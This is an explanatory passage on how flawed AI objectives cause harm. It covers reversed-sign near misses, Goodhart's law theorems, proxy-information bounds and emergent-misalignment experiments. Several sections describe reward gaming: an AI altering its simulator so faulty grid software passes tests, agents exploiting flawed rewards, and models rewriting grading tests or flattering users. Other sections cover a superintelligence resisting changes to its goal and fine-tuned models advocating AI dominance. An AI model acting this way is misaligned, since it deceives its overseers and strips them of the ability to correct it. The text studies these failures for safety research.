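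Yudkowsky considers a patch that gives the AI the objective *U* = *V* + *W*. The added term, *W*, treats the appearance of a piece of paper with a particular long code on it, a harmless event, as the worst possible outcome. If the sign of *U* were reversed, the AI would cover the universe with that paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. A blackmailer would likewise threaten to produce the paper instead of threatening torture.

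The patch fails because the AI can follow the same reasoning as its designers. Nobody would ever write that code on a piece of paper if the AI's objective did not refer to it, so the AI can best prevent the code from being written by removing *W* when it builds a successor, which leaves *V* unprotected. Yudkowsky suggests that designers might instead choose an event that they don't care about but that will happen at least once anyway, so that deleting *W* would not prevent it. They would then have to set its weight carefully, or the AI might neglect everything else to prevent it.

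He would prefer never to give an early AI a full description of human values. It would instead carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the AI's objective might then make it kill everyone, but the objective would not favour torture over death. Similarly, if the raters in the GPT-2 error had given explicit text the same score as any other poor continuation, the reversed reward would have given the model no particular reason to produce it.

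A reader objected that it is hard to learn what people value without also learning what they dread, because values are comparative. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, you have to compare it with being in pain. Another reader pointed out that an AI that treated death and worse fates alike would have no preference if it had to choose between them, and would refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die.

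The comparative objection is especially serious for language models, because their training text contains detailed accounts of torture. Developers can't realistically keep this information out of the models, but they might be able to keep it out of the reward. A model would then know which outcomes are worst, but no part of its training would depend on that ranking. This would be a weaker form of separation, since a system could still use what it knows if its goals changed.

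Sotala and Gloor support the separation principle and suggest adding a simple fallback goal as a further safeguard, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. Designers would need to choose the fallback goal carefully. For example, if the goal was to minimize suffering, a rival AI could threaten to create suffering to get its way.

### How likely a near miss is

Even Yudkowsky thinks few goals would lead to fates worse than death, because most simple goals would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone instead. This is partly why he thinks designers can stay well away from such fates. DiGiovanni also considers the worst suffering risks much less likely than human extinction. A reversed sign in an AI's objective could produce the worst possible outcome only if the AI had an accurate description of what people value and nearly everything else about it worked.

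Simple checks should also catch most errors of this kind. Error-correcting memory protects against cosmic rays, and separate teams could each write the objective and compare their versions. A commenter in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a LessWrong discussion of the GPT-2 error, thought a reversed reward could end up in control only if developers had no automatic checks. Checks are less useful against a faulty definition. Anyone who looks at the output can see a reversed sign, but a definition of happiness could agree with human judgement about every existing mind and fail only for kinds of mind that nobody has built yet.

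Another participant in the same discussion estimated that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective had less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone before anyone noticed the problem. This participant had reversed objectives by mistake many times, and the system had usually just failed to learn. A more worried participant, who would previously have said about 1 in 3,000, lowered that estimate by a factor of ten but replied that the error had already happened at a major AI company.

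The lowest estimate doesn't apply directly to current models, which already know a great deal from pretraining. GPT-2 did too, which is why it could write fluent obscenities instead of failing to learn. But reward changes such models gradually, so there is normally time to check their output. OpenAI had that time with GPT-2 and didn't notice the error until the run was over. Missing such an error would be more dangerous if the model could hide its goals.

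Another doubt is that most failed attempts at alignment might leave no people alive. For instance, an AI that learned to keep its own reward signal switched on would have no use for people. If so, most futures with people would be ones in which alignment had succeeded. If developers succeeded 20% of the time and 5% of failures left people alive, a misaligned AI would be in charge in only one in six of the futures with people (0.04 out of 0.24).

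This reassurance depends on assuming that few failures would leave people alive. If 75% of failures did, as Greenblatt's estimate suggests, misaligned AIs would be in charge in three-quarters of the futures with people in them (0.6 out of 0.8). Those people would not necessarily be suffering, but anyone who expects an AI's slight concern for humans to save humanity has more reason to ask what else the AI would do to them. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an AI kills everyone and then creates new minds.

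Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI with a slightly faulty idea of happiness might still have learned enough from people to avoid creating the most extreme agony, while one with the goal of making paperclips would have no such inhibition if agony were useful to its calculations. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created far fewer conscious minds than a fully aligned one, and so perhaps less suffering. But Tomasik thinks a reversed sign, or a more realistic error like it, could be so devastating that even a very small chance of it would outweigh these considerations. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

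## Mathematical results on incomplete and inaccurate objectives

A near miss is harmful because the error falls in exactly the wrong place. Mathematicians have also studied more ordinary errors, in which an objective leaves out something people value, measures it inaccurately or contains too little information about what they want. Their models all include a true utility, which scores how good an outcome is for people, and a proxy, which the AI maximises instead. The theorems follow from their assumptions, so the dispute is about whether a superintelligence would satisfy those assumptions.

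### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world, *s*, as a list of *L* attributes, all of which people value. True utility, *U*(*s*), rises when any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also increases with every attribute. Once an AI has used up the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute *k* has a floor, *b<sub>k</sub>*, below which it can't fall. The designers reward the AI for only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and the AI keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as possible.

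Their first theorem shows that if this process brings the world to a final state *s*\*, then *s*\*<sub>*k*</sub> = *b<sub>k</sub>* for every omitted attribute *k*, meaning that everything the designers left out ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The AI could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and earn more reward, so *s*\* would not be final. The harm is a side effect, since the AI doesn't have to dislike the omitted attribute to cause it.

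People may still be better off overall if the floor is tolerable and the gains elsewhere are large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and quality, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and every floor is zero.

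| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Early gains lost | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Anyone who watched the system until true utility reached 20 would conclude that the proxy worked well. The damage comes late and adds little to the proxy, which rises by about 0.14 between the last two stages while true utility falls by about 1.86. Because of the squares, each additional unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, an extra unit of revenue uses about seven times as many resources as an extra unit of diversity, but the AI still gives up diversity for revenue because diversity adds nothing to the proxy.

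In this version people can't lose very much. Now let true utility be the sum of the natural logarithms of the four attributes, so that losing a given amount of an attribute matters more when less of it is left. True utility starts at 5.0 and peaks at 6.4, again when all four attributes are at 5. It is −0.7 when diversity and well-being have fallen to 0.1 each and −9.9 when they have fallen to 0.001, and it falls without limit as they approach zero. Reducing both from 0.1 towards zero gains the AI less than 0.002 in combined revenue and quality.

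The second theorem gives the general condition for unlimited loss. Pick any level of utility *u*, however terrible, any proxy that increases with each of the *J* rewarded attributes, and any omitted attribute *k*. There is then some number *B* such that if *b<sub>k</sub>* < *B*, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to *u* or lower. This holds if and only if the set

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

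is compact for every *u*. Here compactness means, loosely, that any change to the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if an AI takes it far enough. The logarithmic example meets the condition. To see this, one can measure each attribute by its logarithm, which has no floor at all. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical conditions, it is enough if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as people get more of it.

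The requirement that a neglected value be able to fall low enough bears most directly on superintelligence. A recommendation system has a limited ability to make a community miserable, but a far more capable system could push a neglected value much lower. An objective that did tolerable harm in a weak system could therefore do extreme harm in a strong one.

Real goods often support each other. Healthy people are more productive, for instance, so an AI rewarded only for productivity would have some reason to look after their health. The model, in which attributes always compete once resources run out, therefore describes the end of the optimization process fairly well, but not the beginning. Once the AI had exploited every way of raising productivity through health, it would face trade-offs again, and by then it might have found a way to produce things without people.

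### Valuing everything at the wrong rates

Cross and colleagues report that a 2026 review by Neth found the omission result insightful but objected that it covers only one type of proxy. An objective could instead include everything people care about but give those things the wrong relative weights, so listing every value may not avoid the problem.

Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes can't grow without limit, some proxy that increases with every attribute will lead to a true utility of η or lower if and only if some efficient state has a true utility that low. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and has learned to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers is efficient, since satisfaction could rise only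 if the AI bought better ingredients and served fewer meals. Some proxy that values both attributes will therefore lead to that outcome.

The result depends on the size of the error. Suppose the recommendation system maximises a weighted sum of all four attributes, and true utility is the plain sum. If diversity and well-being each get half the weight of revenue and quality, true utility ends at 19.0, close to the best possible 20. If they each get a tenth of the weight, it ends at 15.5, slightly below the starting value of 16.

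The result also depends on the shape of the proxy. If the system instead maximises a weighted sum of logarithms, still with a tenth of the weight on diversity and well-being, each of those two attributes ends at 2.1 rather than near zero. If true utility is also logarithmic, it ends at 5.3, up from 5.0 at the start, whereas leaving the two attributes out altogether would have caused an unlimited loss. A small logarithmic weight protects a value far better than no weight, as it does when an AI divides resources between people and a project of its own.

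Cross and colleagues also show that a high rate of agreement between a proxy and true utility guarantees little. They describe the world by *n* numbers between 0 and 1, and let people's values vary smoothly across its possible states. Suppose training ensures that, for a state drawn at random, the proxy differs from true utility by more than α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, some proxy passes this test and leads to the worst possible state. One can construct it by adding a very thin spike to true utility at the worst state. Random checks would almost never land on the spike, but an AI powerful enough to search the whole space would find it and pursue it.

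This result proves that such proxies exist, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the danger, they would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. Still, the result is a reason not to infer safety from average accuracy alone, because an optimiser doesn't visit states at random.

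### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar wording about measures that become targets. The law is only a rule of thumb, since people use targets all the time and many of them work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, investigate when it holds. Their model is

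*M* = *G* + ξ

where *G* is the true goal, *M* is the measure and ξ is the error. For a language model, *M* might be a reward that developers build from human ratings, labels from other AIs and automatic checks, the ingredients listed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

An AI that picks the plans with the highest *M* will get some that are truly good and some whose value *M* overestimates. The mixture depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a good plan has a true value of 10, a useless plan has a true value of 0, and the AI accepts only plans whose *M* is above a threshold. If the threshold is 100, the good plan needs an error above 90 and the useless plan needs one above 100. The table shows how many times more likely the good plan is to be accepted.

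| How errors become rarer | Bar at 20 | Bar at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 | 7 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential: ten times rarer for every 10 points | 10 | 10 |
| Power law: eight times rarer for every doubling | 8 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, which have very thin tails, raising the bar keeps increasing the good plan's advantage. With exponential errors, raising the bar leaves that advantage unchanged. With power-law errors, which have heavy tails, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 90, so raising the bar removes most of the good plan's advantage.

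El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the useless case weak Goodhart and the harmful case strong Goodhart. In one of their examples of strong Goodhart, true values lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected plans rises at first, then falls sharply, and ends at the average for randomly picked plans. Over part of this range, *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the selected plans. The power law in the table shows why, since errors above any given size average one and a half times that size. Useless plans that clear the bar of 100 therefore score 150 on average, while good plans that clear it score only 145 (an average error of 135 plus a true value of 10).

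From the heavy-tailed cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. If ρ is the overall correlation between the measure and the goal, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with what people care about, selection by that measure should be no stricter than the top 49%. A correlation of 0.99 allows selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of anything people care about come close to that, and an AI that chose the best of a million plans would be selecting far more strictly than the top 1%.

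These figures are alarming only if the errors have heavy tails. For normally distributed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a different rough limit, exp(−1/(2α²)), where α is the fraction from the rule of thumb. With a correlation of 0.99, this allows selection down to about one plan in 50 billion, and even beyond that point stricter selection does no harm. The distribution of true values also matters. If exceptionally good plans are more common than exceptionally large errors, the measure becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring plans. In one case, the goal and the error both followed power laws, and the error had the heavier tail. Serious harm began only around the top one in four million, although the rule of thumb would have put the limit near one in 256. A designer can therefore learn very little from the correlation alone about how hard an AI can safely optimise.

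The results so far assume that the errors are unrelated to a plan's true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption and construct a case in which the average true value of the selected plans falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. At every level of true value, the errors average zero and have the same variance, so checking the mean or variance would not reveal the problem. But worse plans have errors with heavier tails, so strict selection ends up favouring the worst plans.

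A superintelligence could plausibly face a situation like this, because the largest errors may come from tampering. The city's AI can improve the illness figures a little by encouraging doctors to miss diagnoses, but it can make the figures as good as it likes if it controls the records and everyone who might correct them. The plans whose figures could be furthest from the truth would then also be among the worst for the residents.

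El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated how addictive the content would be but had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider the simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how an ordinary mistake about one number can produce a very large error in the score of the top-ranked algorithm.

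### Errors in reinforcement learning

Developers often try to limit the damage from errors in the reward by penalizing a model for drifting from the original model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can't limit the damage reliably if the errors have heavy tails. A model can then earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no more useful.

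A model can greatly increase its average reward with little measured drift from the original model if it misbehaves only rarely. Suppose an absurd output mistakenly earns a reward of a million, and the original model would produce an output with that reward once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts. If the new model produces one once in 10,000 attempts, its average reward rises by 100. Its measured drift is only about 0.003, because nearly all of its outputs are the same as before.

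The outcome is much better if the errors have thin tails and are independent of true utility. Relaxing the penalty then lets true utility grow without limit, provided that it has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models and found that their scores appeared to have thin tails. They also searched for token sequences that would earn extreme rewards. If a model had produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its drift would have been about 13, for very little extra reward.

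The assumption that errors are independent of true utility is the weaker part of this reassurance. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the measure is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs, but has normally distributed errors with a mean of zero for mediocre ones. The highest scores then nearly always belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting strictly for high scores gains nothing. They think errors and true utility probably depend on each other in practice, since other researchers have found that heavy optimisation of a learned reward makes outputs worse. "Catastrophic" is also a strong word for their central result, in which people end up no better off than with the original model, since that would be a disappointment if the original model were a harmless chatbot.

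*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often performance falls in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The researchers created pairs of true and proxy rewards that differed by varying amounts, then trained agents on the proxies with increasing intensity. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the drop was common but far from inevitable.

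They explain the drop geometrically. Each possible way of behaving is a point inside a many-sided solid, and the true reward and the proxy are two directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, an agent that moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward at first. Eventually it hits a face of the solid and has to slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. The recommendation system did much the same when it ran out of spare resources and started to trade diversity for revenue. A drop is less likely when the angle is smaller, which supports the common-sense view that better proxies are safer.

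In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a practical conclusion from the earlier theorems without proving a new one. To know which case applies, a developer would have to know the tail of the error distribution. That requires an exact description of the true goal, and a developer who had one wouldn't need a proxy. Since nobody can tell in advance when optimising the proxy will stop serving the true goal, Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They also consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for such systems, because the error in a proxy for complicated human preferences can grow in so many ways.

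Not knowing where the breaking point is gives a good reason for a safety margin, but it is not evidence that the breaking point is close. The argument that strong Goodhart is the default depends on a judgement about how errors behave in complicated situations, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested provide at least slight evidence against that judgement.

### How much information a safe objective needs

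The models of heavy-tailed error often predict that results will return to average if an AI optimises an inaccurate measure too hard. But for a powerful system, an average result could be terrible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains why by comparing two forms of ignorance.

A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. It is useless but safe because it lacks the skill to cause a disaster. A superintelligent robot that competently pursues a randomly chosen goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, and almost no arrangement picked without regard to human values would be good for people. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result worse than some threshold between the two robots' levels of performance.

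They give the example of an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. But most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high, so a highly competent AI raises the permitted readings, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid has fewer outages until it suffers a catastrophic one. Engineers could forbid this trick once they thought of it, but there are too many others to list.

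Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer must tell an AI to prevent such results. Their theorem covers consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome and not how the AI brings it about. Rules about actions, such as a ban on lying, fall outside it. True utility lies between −1 and 1. For the AI to perform at or above the threshold *t* on average, its objective must contain at least

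*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))]

bits of information about what people want, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The baseline, *b*, reflects how well an AI would do by competently pursuing an objective that had nothing to do with human values. (It is the average true utility of the result plus half its standard deviation.) The remaining quantity, *p*, is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome has the best chance.

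Let the threshold be 0.5 and the baseline 0.01. The expression in square brackets is then

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

That is tiny, but the designer has to divide it by *p*, the chance of attaining a given outcome. If *p* is one in a million, the objective must contain about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel. If *p* is one in a trillion, it must contain about 0.3 terabytes, or a million short novels.

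The division by *p* is there because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. In effect, the objective ranks all imaginable outcomes, and the AI goes down the ranking until it reaches one it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the AI will on average go through about a million entries. The designer therefore has to make a large part of the first million or so entries safe, not just put one excellent outcome at the top, and getting each of those entries right takes some information.

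### How far the bound depends on its assumptions

The result depends heavily on *p* and much less on the baseline. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the figure in square brackets only from 2.3 to about 9 bits. Marklund and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a safe objective for a coding agent might take millions or billions of terabytes. They reason that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer would need a huge number of them. But picking out some safe outcome takes much less information than describing one in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. With a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion for the figure in square brackets to reach one terabyte. That might be realistic if an outcome meant an exact arrangement of atoms, but it is a much stronger assumption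 than a baseline of 0.01.

An even more important assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the others. This is plainly false of human preferences, since someone who says they don't want a blackout on Monday probably doesn't want one on Tuesday either.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes come in groups whose members are all equally good. The designer can therefore describe a whole group at once, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about the others. The same formula applies, except that *p* is now the chance that the AI can attain at least one outcome in the group. They argue that this hardly helps, because if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances, a group of them is no easier to attain than a single member.

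That argument relies on an extreme case, and the opposite extreme gives a completely different answer. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The AI can then attain at least one of them about 63% of the time, and the minimum falls from 290 kilobytes to less than four bits. Real cases must lie between these extremes. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of detailed futures, and a capable AI could nearly always bring about one of them. The theorem leaves open whether a manageable number of such broad descriptions could cover everything people care about. The omission results are a reason to doubt it, since the example above leaves out privacy, cost and everything else an AI might trade away.

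Even the larger figures may be achievable. Developers train language models on many terabytes of text, and some of it contains information about what people want. But in the theorem, only information that shapes the objective itself counts, not everything the model has learned about human values.

The theorem also concerns an AI that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan for its objective. Maier and colleagues point out that training never produces a perfect maximiser, because data, computing power and network capacity are all limited. They treat this as an additional danger, but it also weakens the link between the theorems and real systems. A model that follows a collection of learned habits does not search all possible outcomes for the highest score. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that current systems usually stop learning before release and don't explicitly optimise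 an outcome when people use them. They leave to future research the question of whether such systems could still behave as if they did.

The bound therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much data developers need, but it does explain why a fixed objective that works for a weak system may fail for a strong one. It also shows that the problem would be manageable if human values generalised well from a modest number of examples, or if the AI didn't pursue a fixed objective to the limit.

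### Remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm in their model disappears if the AI has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In their example, the recommendation system could use spare resources to raise revenue and quality to 3.7 each, but it couldn't take anything from diversity or well-being. True utility would rise from 16 to 19.5 and stay there. However, the AI would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, and if the designers could list them all, they could have put them in the objective.

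Designers could instead update the objective as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much people currently care about an attribute by its sensitivity, the gain in true utility per unit of resources spent on it. In the example, this is 1/(2*s*) for an attribute at level *s*. Sensitivity starts at 0.25 for revenue and quality and only 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to reward revenue and quality. When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being matter more, and the designers should stop the system or change its reward.

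Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if designers keep rewarding the most sensitive attributes, true utility keeps rising until the leading sensitivities are equal. The proof requires an AI that doesn't waste resources. Otherwise it might ruin an attribute omitted from its reward for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The AI must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their ability to change its reward. A superintelligence might well meet neither of the last two requirements, since it could act much faster than people and would have an instrumental reason to protect its current goal.

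Another approach is to limit how hard the AI optimises. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that stops training as soon as going further could lower any possible true reward within that angle. In their experiments, this prevented a drop in the true reward every time. Stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against every possible true reward within the angle, though only one is real. If the designers underestimate the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't drop.

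Cross and colleagues recommend studying quantilizers, AIs that choose at random from, for example, the best 1% of actions instead of always taking the best one. This makes any given action at most 100 times more likely than it would be under random choice. A disastrous action that random choice would produce once in a billion times would therefore happen at most once in ten million. A maximiser would take that action every time if it had the highest score. The protection depends on how rarely random choice produces disasters, and many small risks can add up if the AI acts often.

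Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable limit of this kind can make an AI beneficial as well as prevent harm. Their AI maximises its proxy but pays a penalty for departing from uninformed behaviour. However little information about human values the designers can convey, some combination of proxy and penalty strength makes the AI do better than any uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies would actually turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because the AI must be neither too weak nor too strong. The theorem shows that a right amount of optimisation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. A strict limit also means giving up much of what people want from a superintelligence, such as a cure for cancer that no human would have thought of.

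They therefore suggest that an AI should keep learning what people want while it acts. It could get feedback from people who see what it is doing, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from observing human life. This would relax the assumption that the designer must rank all possible outcomes in advance. The grid's AI, for example, could ask whether it may raise the permitted sensor readings, and its designers would need to judge only the options that came up. For this to work, the AI must notice which of its options are questionable, describe them honestly and care about the answer. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when continual updating would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

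## Experiments in which flawed training spreads

The theorems don't settle what a flawed objective does to a real system, but researchers can test this by changing one part of a system's training and comparing the result with a system trained without the change. In early experiments, the harm was limited to the task with the flaw. Later experiments, with language models, found that flawed training on one task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

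### Simulated agents with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road. They then compared small neural networks with larger ones trained on the same reward. In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

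In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. Small networks steered their self-driving cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the slip road, because motorway traffic moves faster if nobody joins it. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

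Whether an outcome counts as worse depends partly on who is judging it. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks did more to reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues took cost as the true reward, with a patient who had little money in mind, but a well-insured patient would probably prefer the larger network.

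More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting generally improved on both the flawed reward and the true one as they grew larger. Most of the flawed rewards had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, but this offered little protection. Several of them still led to bad outcomes, as the results on Goodhart's law would suggest.

Each of these small networks learned one task from scratch, so the experiments couldn't show whether a flaw in one task affects others. Researchers have since found language models exploiting their rewards in many ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists padded answers, flattery, invented reasoning and rewriting the tests that grade the work. It also reports evidence that such shortcuts can develop into broader deception.

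### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known evidence that flawed training spreads is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered by accident. They reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

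The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to these questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers contained violent advice, and one included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

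The researchers picked questions that give a model an opening to express bad intentions, so the 20% is not a rate for ordinary use. Even on these questions, about four in five answers were not misaligned.

In a control experiment, users asked for similar insecure code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on these examples, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant in the original training examples put users at risk without telling them.

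In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each kind of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones. Earlier safety training made little difference. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers.

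### A bad character or ordinary generalisation

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A villain or a reckless joker is more likely than a careful assistant to give harmful help, so training on harmful help makes the model more likely to imitate those characters, including the rest of their behaviour.

A toy calculation shows why the teaching control fits this account. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is playing a careful assistant rather than a malicious one. The careful assistant writes insecure code without being asked 5% of the time, and the malicious one 90% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 18, so after three answers they are nearly 6 to 1 in its favour. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it and the odds wouldn't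 change. Real training is less tidy, and the calculation leaves out a third possibility, an assistant that is careless about code but otherwise decent.

The strongest evidence for the account comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, and found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others to sarcasm. Adding the most powerful feature to an ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results with four open-weight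 models. Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The account also predicts that bad examples should do less damage if something else already explains them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples and removed it before testing. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but far less misalignment spread to other topics. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention bad behaviour had no such benefit. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole during training.

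One of their datasets taught models to profess unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this too caused some broad misalignment. The result is hard to explain if broad misalignment comes simply from training on evil behavior. Tan and colleagues think the model still perceives malice in such answers, which is possible but hard to check.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) favour a simpler explanation, in which bad behaviour spreads most to questions the model already represents as similar to its training examples. They took 822 real user prompts that could be answered harmfully and, before any fine-tuning, measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average training example. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to that average tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning,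 with an average correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before it.

They also compared fine-tuned models with models they had told to act evil. The instructed models showed no consistent link between distance and bad behaviour. If bad training merely switched on a general evil character, the two groups should have looked alike. The datasets also did not all produce the same internal change. Removing the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

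The correlation looks somewhat stronger than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the best result. Their automatic judge agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Telling a model to play a villain may also differ from training it to be one. The two explanations seem compatible, because the characters account for the kind of behaviour that spreads, while similarity to the training examples helps explain where it appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions the damage would affect.

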